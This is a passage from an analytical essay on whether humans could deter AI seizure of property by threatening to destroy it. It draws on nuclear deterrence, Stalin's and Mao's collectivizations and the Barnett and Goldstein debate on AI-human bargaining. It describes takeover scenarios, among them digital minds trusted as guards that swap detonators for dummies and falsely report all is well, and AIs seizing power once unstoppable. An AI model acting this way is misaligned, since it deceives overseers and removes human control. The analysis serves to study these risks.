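Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani gave the sceptics' case in a 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The attacker has to find every submarine, silo and mobile launcher at about the same moment, and one missed submarine would ruin any victory. It can't rehearse the strike on the real targets. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and recordings of submarine noise. A president told that an AI had located all of China's weapons might reasonably not believe it.

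Others doubt that AI would help the attacker more than the defender. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist argues that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure. They note that nobody can hack nuclear weapons directly, because the weapons are simple and not networked, but they allow that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

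These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon end nuclear deterrence, but most of them don't help the owner of a steel mill. A seizer doesn't need to be perfect, because capturing nine mills out of ten intact is still a good result. It can rehearse on its own mills, and if its first attempt fails, it loses the use of one mill and learns something for the next. It also knows where the mills are, while a nuclear attacker has to find submarines in the ocean. The sceptics' point that carries over best is that hiding and faking things can be cheap.

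Winter-Levy also suggests that if a country used AI to get more out of intelligence it was already collecting, its rivals might not notice the change. Similarly, a digital majority wouldn't announce that it had found a way to disable the charges, so an owner could go on relying on a threat that no longer worked.

### Showing the threat without exposing it

Showing the explosives to the seizer removes doubt that they exist but makes them easier to disable. If the owner hides them so well that the seizer thinks there is only a 30% chance they exist, expected destruction, *x*, is about 0.29, even if the explosives would work perfectly. If the owner lets the seizer inspect them, the seizer may have an even chance of disabling them, which makes *x* 0.48. Both values are far below the 0.85 that the owner needs.

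Missile submarines avoid this dilemma because everyone knows they exist and almost nobody knows where they are. A mill can't move, but its owner can show that the charges exist and hide where they are. After demonstrating the charges, the owner could place 100 identical sealed boxes around the mill, only ten of which contain explosives. If the seizer's robots have time to open 40 boxes, they will disable about four charges, whereas without the decoys they could disable all ten. This fails if the seizer can detect explosives without opening the boxes.

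Dispersal is another defence. China has built about 320 missile silos. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised a New York Times report in late 2026, Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help find and destroy the country's missiles.

A mill's owner could spread the triggers among several guards. Suppose one guard holds the only trigger, and the seizer has an even chance of stopping that guard in time. If five guards in different places can each set off the charges alone, the seizer, at the same odds against each, stops all five only 3% of the time. But if each guard has a 0.5% chance per year of setting off the charges by accident, going from one guard to five raises the chance of an accident over 30 years from 14% to 53%.

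Nuclear powers face the same trade-off. Winter-Levy expects threatened countries to drive their mobile launchers faster and let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and both make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib think some countries might build systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch, which they call extraordinarily dangerous.

A faster trigger leaves the seizer less time to act, but it also leaves the defender less time to check whether the attack is real. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how hypersonic missiles and other new weapons shorten the warning of a nuclear strike and so push countries towards automated retaliation. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian article about work by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, recounts that in October 1960 an American radar in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported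 a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false because a real attack would involve far more. An automatic trigger connected to either system could have started a nuclear war.

Mill owners have less reason than nuclear powers to act on an uncertain warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that countries which fear losing their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Such a country may prefer to launch its missiles before it loses them. An owner who blows up the mill on suspicion just loses it sooner than the seizer would have taken it, so the owner has good reason to wait for better evidence. How long the owner can safely wait depends on the seizer. If the switch gives a guard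 an hour to check an alarm, a seizer that can disable the charges in ten minutes has more than enough time.

Electronic switches have also become less safe, because AI systems in 2026 are very good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't take over a nuclear warning system outright, but could use such flaws to confuse it or slow it down. A short delay might be all a seizer needs. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* also describes nuclear command and communication systems as especially vulnerable. A mill owner has far less money than a nuclear power to protect the equivalent wires and alarms.

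### Hiring the seizer as a guard

A seizer may not have to win a race if owners gradually give it control of their property. Suppose the owner of the steel mill hires digital minds to run the furnaces because they are cheaper than human workers. A few years later they take over maintenance, then the alarms. Eventually they inspect the explosives too, since no human employee still has the skill. The digital majority now controls the links that were supposed to stop it, without having attacked the mill. It could replace the detonators with dummies during a routine service and report that everything works. *p* would then be close to 100%, and an intruder alarm would not help because the digital minds already work in the mill.

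Anthony Aguirre claims in the subtitle of *Control Inversion*, an essay announced on the website Keep the Future Human, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. They wouldn't need to plan this from the start. A mill owner's digital minds could do honest work for years and decide to take the mill only when they noticed that nobody could stop them.

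Owners might foresee this and still let it happen. Suppose there are 1,000 identical rigged mills, and the majority has to seize all of them or none, because taking one would end the peace with the other owners. Each mill earns 5 a year, and human guards cost its owner 2 a year. If every owner pays for guards, average *x* is 0.95. An owner who hands the guarding to digital minds saves 2 a year and lowers the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. About 105 owners could do this before the average fell below 0.85. Every owner would like to be one of them, but if too many do it, the owners who kept their human guards lose their mills as well.

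The owners could agree that only humans may guard the explosives, and inspect each other's mills to check. Mechanical triggers that an ordinary person can take apart and understand would help. Digital minds could still run the furnaces, so this would cost much less than going back to human labour throughout. It would probably protect the explosives for a while, but digital minds that work in a mill for ten years are likely to learn the guards' routes and the layout of the wiring.

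## Seizers who can replace the property or bear its loss

Even if human guards keep the explosives in working order, the threat can fail because losing the property wouldn't hurt the seizer enough. The seizer may be able to replace the property by getting the same use from somewhere else, such as a second steel mill. Or it may absorb the loss and carry on without the mill, as an army does when it runs short of food and keeps marching.

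### Property that is cheap to replace

Suppose the digital majority learns to build steel mills so cheaply that one is worth only 12 to it instead of 100. The explosives then threaten a much smaller loss, but the majority also has too little to gain from an attack, so it leaves the mill alone.

The owner can't count on this for long, because the progress that makes mills cheap to build would probably make attacks cheap too. Humans would also have less to offer in trade. The table shows one possible sequence.

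| Stage | Value to the seizer (*V*) | Cost of seizing (*K*) | Gain from peace (*B*) | Expected destruction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills are expensive | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Mills become cheap | 12 | 5 | 10 | none |
| Attacks become cheap | 12 | 1 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Trade with humans dries up | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

By the last stage, the owner needs explosives almost as reliable as at the beginning, to protect something the seizer barely wants.

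In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that wants humans' zinc leaves them alone if they produce only enough for themselves, because robbing them would take energy and attention it could use better elsewhere. He adds that a self-sufficient superintelligence could still do great harm as a side effect of its other projects, for example by polluting. He suggests that humans might offer it something to stop, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce. But it's unclear what they could offer, since it needs nothing from them. Threatening to blow up a steel mill wouldn't help either, because the superintelligence doesn't want the mill.

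A seizer may also want the land under the mill. In Osborne's tax model, landowners fare worst because they can't destroy their land. If the majority plans to cover the site with solar panels, it would have to demolish the mill anyway, so a threat to blow up the building wouldn't deter the seizure.

### What explosives can destroy

Bombing property destroys its structure but leaves nearly all of its material behind. A bombed steel mill leaves steel and brick, and a bombed data centre leaves silicon, copper and aluminium. Fire can also destroy information, such as the only copy of a design. The seizer's loss depends on the cost of rebuilding, which falls as energy and skilled labour get cheaper.

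The energy humans could release by using every nuclear weapon in the world on their own property is a rough upper limit on their destructive power. If there are about 12,000 warheads and they average 200 kilotons each (a reasonable assumption), they would release about 10<sup>19</sup> joules. Sunlight delivers that much energy to Earth in about a minute.

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the Sun's total output at 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. At that rate, the Sun takes about 26 billionths of a second to give off as much energy as all those warheads would. This comparison shows that humans couldn't destroy a meaningful share of the raw matter and energy that an advanced seizer could use. It is a poor guide to industrial damage, since a small bomb in the right place can wreck a chip plant.

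Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe. They considered only technology that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their plan is to take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors, which beam back energy for more mining.

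Each batch takes five years to process, but the growth is exponential. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

The timetable is probably too short. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, points out that the waste heat would melt the mining equipment. If all of the Sun's output went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. On this calculation, the project would hit its heat limit after about two decades and then take decades to millennia longer than planned. The post suggests avoiding this by building thinner collectors or by mining asteroids, which shed heat more easily. Either way,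 a seizer with machines in space would soon have far more than humans could threaten to destroy.

### While Earth's industry is all there is

Before the digital majority could mine Mercury, someone would have to build the first solar panels, robots and rockets, and the factories that can do so are all on Earth. If humans own most of these factories and can destroy them, digital minds in their early years might lose their only source of new hardware. They would be in a similar position to China, which can't yet replace Taiwan's chip plants. So the threat is strongest before the majority has built a second industrial base, even a small one, somewhere that humans can't reach.

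How much a seizer would mind a delay depends on what it wants. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion bright galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries some of these out of reach over billions of years, so a year's delay would mean losing very roughly one galaxy.

That is a negligible share of 4.1 billion, but a galaxy like the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. A seizer that wanted as many stars as possible would therefore give up the whole Earth to avoid a year's delay. Humans who could delay it by ten years would have enormous leverage. Such a seizer would also resent anything else that slowed it down, including long negotiations and land set aside for human farms.

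Some things cannot be replaced at any price. If the only person who knows how to repair an old machine dies, that knowledge is lost. Destroying an unread manuscript, a rare species or a mind that nobody has copied would also be a permanent loss. If an owner threatens to burn the manuscript, even a seizer with vast amounts of solar power could not replace it.

However, the seizer can often remove this kind of threat without a fight by making a copy. It could photograph the manuscript during a friendly visit, or pay the repairer to train a robot. The owner should therefore be careful about whom they let in, although refusing all visitors gives up whatever the seizer would have paid for access. A copy may be worth less than the original to a seizer that cares about history. But uniqueness gives the owner leverage only if the seizer wants the property. Most family photographs, for example, are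 irreplaceable but have little value to an invading army.

### Soviet livestock

The Soviet Union shows that a seizer can absorb a huge loss. From late 1929, Stalin's government forced peasants to join collective farms and hand over their land, horses and most of their other animals. Many peasants killed their livestock first. *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*, by the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, lists this slaughter as a form of resistance, along with women's riots, theft and deliberately slow work.

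According to the website Communist Crimes, the number of horses fell from 34 million in 1929 to 16 million in 1933, and the number of cattle from 68.3 million to 38.6 million. The historian Stephan Merl argues in *Soviet Collectivization under Stalin, 1925 to 1953* that most of the horses and cows died inside the collective farms, from disease or lack of fodder. He warns that officials under pressure from Stalin had good reason to blame peasant sabotage for their own failures. The herd figures therefore show how much loss the state could bear, but overstate how much the owners inflicted on purpose.

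At first the resistance seemed to work. By March 1930 about 55% of peasant households had joined collective farms, at least on paper. Stalin then published an article accusing local officials of being "dizzy with success", and within three months more than half of those households had left. The slaughter may have contributed to this retreat, but so may the riots, the many complaints to Moscow and the need to sow the spring crops.

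The retreat did not last. Officials imposed heavy taxes and delivery quotas on peasants who stayed outside the collectives, and sold the property of those who couldn't pay. Siegelbaum reports that 53% of households were in collective farms by July 1931 and 61.5% a year later. By 1936 the figure was about 90%.

The peasants did get one lasting concession. According to the introduction to *Socialist Agricultural Policy*, the volume that contains Merl's chapter, Stalin met resistance in 1930 and then let members of collective farms keep private plots and a few animals. Under detailed new rules in 1935, Time magazine reported, each household could own a cow, three calves, two sows with their young, 14 sheep and goats, and any number of beehives, poultry and rabbits. According to *The Second Kolkhoz Charter*, Stalin reportedly favoured plots of at least half a hectare. He could be generous because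 families who fed themselves from their plots could survive on very low pay from the collective.

The state bore the loss of livestock mainly by passing it on to the peasants. It took 22.6 million tonnes of grain for the cities and for export in 1933, up from 10.8 million in 1928, although the harvest had shrunk. Famine killed at least five million people. Tractors were supposed to replace the dead horses, but Merl finds that they never fully made up for the lost animal power during the 1930s.

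It also wanted control of the countryside, which no amount of slaughter could prevent. Destroying property does little to deter a seizer that mainly wants something else, as with China and Taiwan's chip plants.

Merl doubts that the Soviet state needed collective farms to pay for its factories. In Eastern Europe after 1948, peasants who still farmed their own land helped to finance industry through compulsory deliveries for more than a decade. If Merl is right, Stalin could have had much of the grain without losing the herds, and a government that cared only about output would not have collectivized. Owners who rely on a seizer's economic self-interest may be facing a seizer that cares more about obedience.

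The peasants' slaughter of their livestock was also not a threat in the usual sense, because millions of families acted separately and mostly without warning. Nobody could have promised Stalin that the slaughter would stop if he left them alone. An organised group of owners might have won more concessions with the same number of animals.

### Draft animals in China

China's collectivization was much less violent, which makes the effect of the owners' incentives easier to measure. For *There Will Be Killing*, Chen and Lan (2016) collected yearly records of oxen, horses and other draft animals from 1,600 counties. Between 1955 and 1957, the government moved 96% of China's 550 million peasants into collectives. Before this, a peasant could rent out a draft animal for about 40 yuan a year, almost half of what an able-bodied man earned. The collectives abolished these rents and bought the animals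 at low prices, payable over three to five years.

Many owners expected never to be paid for their animals, so they killed them for the meat and hides. Peasants in one village in Hebei province did so even though officials had promised fairly decent compensation, because they could see there was no money to pay it.

Chen and Lan compared the 569 counties that began collectivizing in 1955 with the 1,031 that began in 1956. Herds in both groups had been growing at similar rates, then shrank in the first group and, a year later, in the second. A drought or a national fall in meat prices would probably have hit both groups at once, so the delay suggests that collectivization was the cause. Chen and Lan estimate the total loss at 12 to 15% of the herd, or 7.4 to 9.5 million animals, compared with the herd's size if its earlier growth had continued.

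They also checked whether the animals had died of neglect in the collectives, as Merl says of the Soviet herds. Leaving out the later years, when neglect would have shown up, they still found an immediate drop of about 5%. Trade in cowhides jumped at the same time. Losses were larger where more peasants had owned their land and animals securely before collectivization, and where collectives were bigger, so each owner could expect a smaller share of what the animal produced.

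These peasants could credibly threaten to kill their oxen, because a dead ox gave them beef to eat and a hide to sell, which was better than a promise of instalments. The steel mill owner, by contrast, gets nothing from blowing up the mill. The government seems to have understood the peasants' incentive, because it cut the prices it paid for beef cattle and hides in 1955 and 1956. It also tried to ban deliberate slaughter, but peasants could say that an animal had been old or sick, and under the official guideline offenders were only to be "seriously criticized and educated".

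None of this stopped collectivization. The country had fewer than 15,000 tractors in 1957, so the government could not replace the animals with machines and accepted a smaller harvest. The government was after grain, and Chen and Lan estimate that collectivization cut grain output by 7%. They attribute five percentage points of this to lower productivity and only about one to the loss of animals.

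### How digital minds could bear a loss

Digital minds could absorb some losses that would ruin a human government. An explosion in a data centre kills the minds inside only if they have no copies elsewhere, and copies take up little room. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond built from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per gram. They take 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for storing the connections in a human brain. If each digital mind needed that much, backups of a thousand minds for every living human would weigh about 130 kilograms. At the density researchers have achieved with DNA, they would weigh about 11 tonnes, which a single truck could carry.

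Even if the minds had backups, an explosion would destroy whatever they had learned since the last copy, and they would need new computers to run on. Some might regard being restored from a copy as a form of death. But an owner who had rigged an inhabited data centre with explosives would no longer be holding hostages in the usual sense, and the harm to things the seizer already has (*H* in the model) would be mostly the price of the hardware.

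Thompson thinks that backups would also make a superintelligence patient, because it would have no natural lifespan and most of its existence would lie in the future. Patience weakens the threat by making delay easier to bear. If a seizer has to wait five years to rebuild a factory, the wait reduces the factory's present value by 38% at a discount rate of 10% a year, but by only about 5% at a rate of 1%. However, a patient seizer also cares more about future trade with the owner, which strengthens one of the reasons for leaving the owner in peace.

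Rapid growth has a similar effect. If an economy grows at a steady rate, destroying part of its capital sets it back by however long it takes to regain its former size. The table compares an economy that doubles every 20 years, as a fairly fast-growing human economy does, with one that doubles every year.

| Share of the seizer's capital destroyed | Setback if the economy doubles every 20 years | Setback if it doubles every year |
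|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 20 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 66 years | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 133 years | 6.6 years |

These figures hold only if what survives can grow as fast as before, which might not be true if the explosion destroyed every chip plant and left only office buildings. They also give the setback in years, and each year is worth a great deal in an economy that doubles annually. Even an eight-week delay might matter to a majority in a race against a rival.

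Digital minds may also want something other than gain, such as to be safe from humans, to punish them or to have them out of the way, and blowing up a steel mill would prevent none of that. Owners would find it hard to know what digital minds want, because even the companies that build AI systems know little about what those systems want. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave an older model, Claude 3 Opus, the chance to object to tasks it disliked. In one version they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish. Humans who threatened to burn something that a digital majority didn't care about would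 make a similar mistake on a larger scale.

### Would AIs settle with humans?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, thinks that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would probably compromise rather than go to war. He relies on Fearon's standard argument about the costs of war. He points out that economists already assume people, firms and countries care only about their own interests, yet their models don't predict constant fighting. He sees no reason why those models should fail when one side is an AI or is much stronger than the other.

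Barnett has noticed that people accept this reasoning in other cases. Most of those he asks expect genetically engineered humans and digital copies of human minds to trade with ordinary humans, even after becoming far more intelligent. When he asks why AIs would be different, they usually answer that the others would share human values. Barnett replies that in the standard models, the prospect of losses from war keeps the peace, whether or not the two sides share values. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if AI transforms the economy this century.

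Barnett's critics think that humans and AIs would have trouble agreeing on who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of everything, and the AIs are 99% sure of victory while the humans think their own chances are even. Each side expects to win its chance of victory times the remaining 80%, so the AIs will not accept less than 79% of the total and the humans will not accept less than 40%. No division satisfies both. Barnett replies that people already misjudge their chances, yet most live in peace, so it isn't obvious why replacing one of two irrational sides with a rational one should make war more likely. The critics also compare future humans, who would consume much and produce little, to landlords after a communist takeover.

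One critic grants that AIs would prefer a settlement but asks how good it would be. An AI won't give humans more than it would lose by getting rid of them, and it would probably lose far less by killing or starving humanity than by supporting everyone. So humans would have to make up the difference by threatening to destroy resources. Suppose all of Earth's resources are worth 100 to the AI and supporting the present population takes 40. If the AI would lose 2 by getting rid of humans, and they could destroy another 10 in the process, it will offer them at most 12, which would support only three people in ten at today's standard of living.

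The critic estimates that even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would need some six million square kilometres, or about 4% of the world's land. Farming now takes up about a third of the world's land. The critic doubts that humans, even with every nuclear weapon, could threaten enough damage to make it worthwhile for AIs to leave them all this land once AIs had spread so widely that nobody could switch them off. The physical estimate above supports that doubt for the long run, but it doesn't show what humans could do while AIs still depended on a few hundred large data centres.

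Barnett answers that a tiny share of a much larger economy could still make humans very rich. *Agenda*, an online proposal for trading with AIs, describes a superhuman AI that is 99.9% sure it could take over and offers to let humans keep 0.1% of the reachable universe if they don't resist. That share is about four million galaxies by Armstrong and Sandberg's count. This is an excellent deal for humans if the AI keeps its word after they stop resisting. But most of this wealth lies in the future, and the critic argues that people need food and land now, when those resources are scarce and matter most to an AI that wants to grow quickly.

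### When the difference in power becomes extreme

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein is less optimistic than Barnett about the same bargaining models. Goldstein, who co-wrote the proposal for AI rights with Peter Salib, considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity. In his version of the model, war destroys a share *d* of everything the two sides are fighting over.

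If the AIs are certain to win, humans can get at most *d*, just as the owner in the $100 example could bargain only over the last dollar. Goldstein says that such models stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger, because the losses from fighting shrink towards zero. Barnett is right that the models still formally apply to very unequal parties, but they predict that the weaker one gets almost nothing.

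A threat to destroy property is an attempt to keep *d* well above zero even though the AIs are sure to win. Ants can't do this, but humans who own the data centres might, though they may not be able to keep doing it as the economy grows. If humans can destroy property worth 10 in an economy worth 100, *d* is 10%. If the economy grows to 10,000 and they can still destroy only the same property, *d* falls to 0.1%.

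Goldstein gives several reasons why the two sides might misjudge each other. AI systems are hard to interpret and behave unpredictably in new situations. No AI has ever fought a war with humanity, so nobody has a record to learn from. Many people also assume that AIs will always be obedient, so they would see no need to bargain. If human owners overestimate how much their explosives matter, they may reject the best offer they will get.

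He also expects the usual limits on war to be missing. Armies sometimes spare the enemy's farms and homes because they want the enemy to spare theirs. AIs may have no farms, homes or civilians of their own, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. Many data centres are also in or near cities, which makes it hard for either side to attack the other's computers without killing people.

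### Bargains based on a threat that is getting weaker

Suppose the digital majority promises to leave humans 40 units of the economy's output a year, and the humans promise not to use their explosives. At first, an explosion would cost the majority 50 units a year, so it has good reason to pay. If growth, backups and better ways of disabling the charges reduce that cost by a tenth each year, it falls below 40 in the third year. From then on, the majority would do better to stop paying and accept the explosion.

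Goldstein calls this kind of change a power shift and thinks it would be unusually severe between humans and AIs. More data and computing power make AI systems steadily more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. The declining side can foresee that the other side will later take back any concessions it makes today. This has often led the declining side to attack while it still could, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

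That reasoning applies to humans who could still shut the AIs down, but not to an owner whose only weapon is the power to blow up their own mill, because doing so early gains them nothing. They are better off taking whatever they can get while the threat is worth something. A majority that understands this can offer a little less each year, and the owner will keep accepting. This decline could be entirely peaceful. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain through gradual shifts in power, and that sudden shifts are more dangerous. If the majority might learn overnight how to disable every charge, neither side can say how much the promise should be worth the day before.

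Some agreements themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are a deal that lets AIs improve themselves and a deal that makes them accept an off-switch, since either one changes who would win the next dispute. An agreement to remove the explosives would do the same. Schelling might advise removing them one at a time, but that protects the owner only until the last charge is gone.

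Goldstein proposes making peace more likely by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs a place in democratic politics. He also takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that hostile powers publish "price lists" for the damage they might do to each other. Humans could announce, for example, which computing cluster they would destroy for each city AIs destroyed. The list would need regular revision, because a cluster that matches a city in value today might be a trivial loss in ten years. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities deals with this problem more directly, but humans would have to impose the limits while they still had the power.

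Growth helps the owners in one way, by shrinking a fixed payment as a share of output. If the economy produces 100 a year when the majority promises humans 40, and output then doubles every year, the payment is about 0.04% of output after ten years. By then the explosives would have little influence on whether the majority pays, but it might keep paying such a small sum to avoid a quarrel, because it fears the precedent that Assadi describes, or out of mild goodwill.
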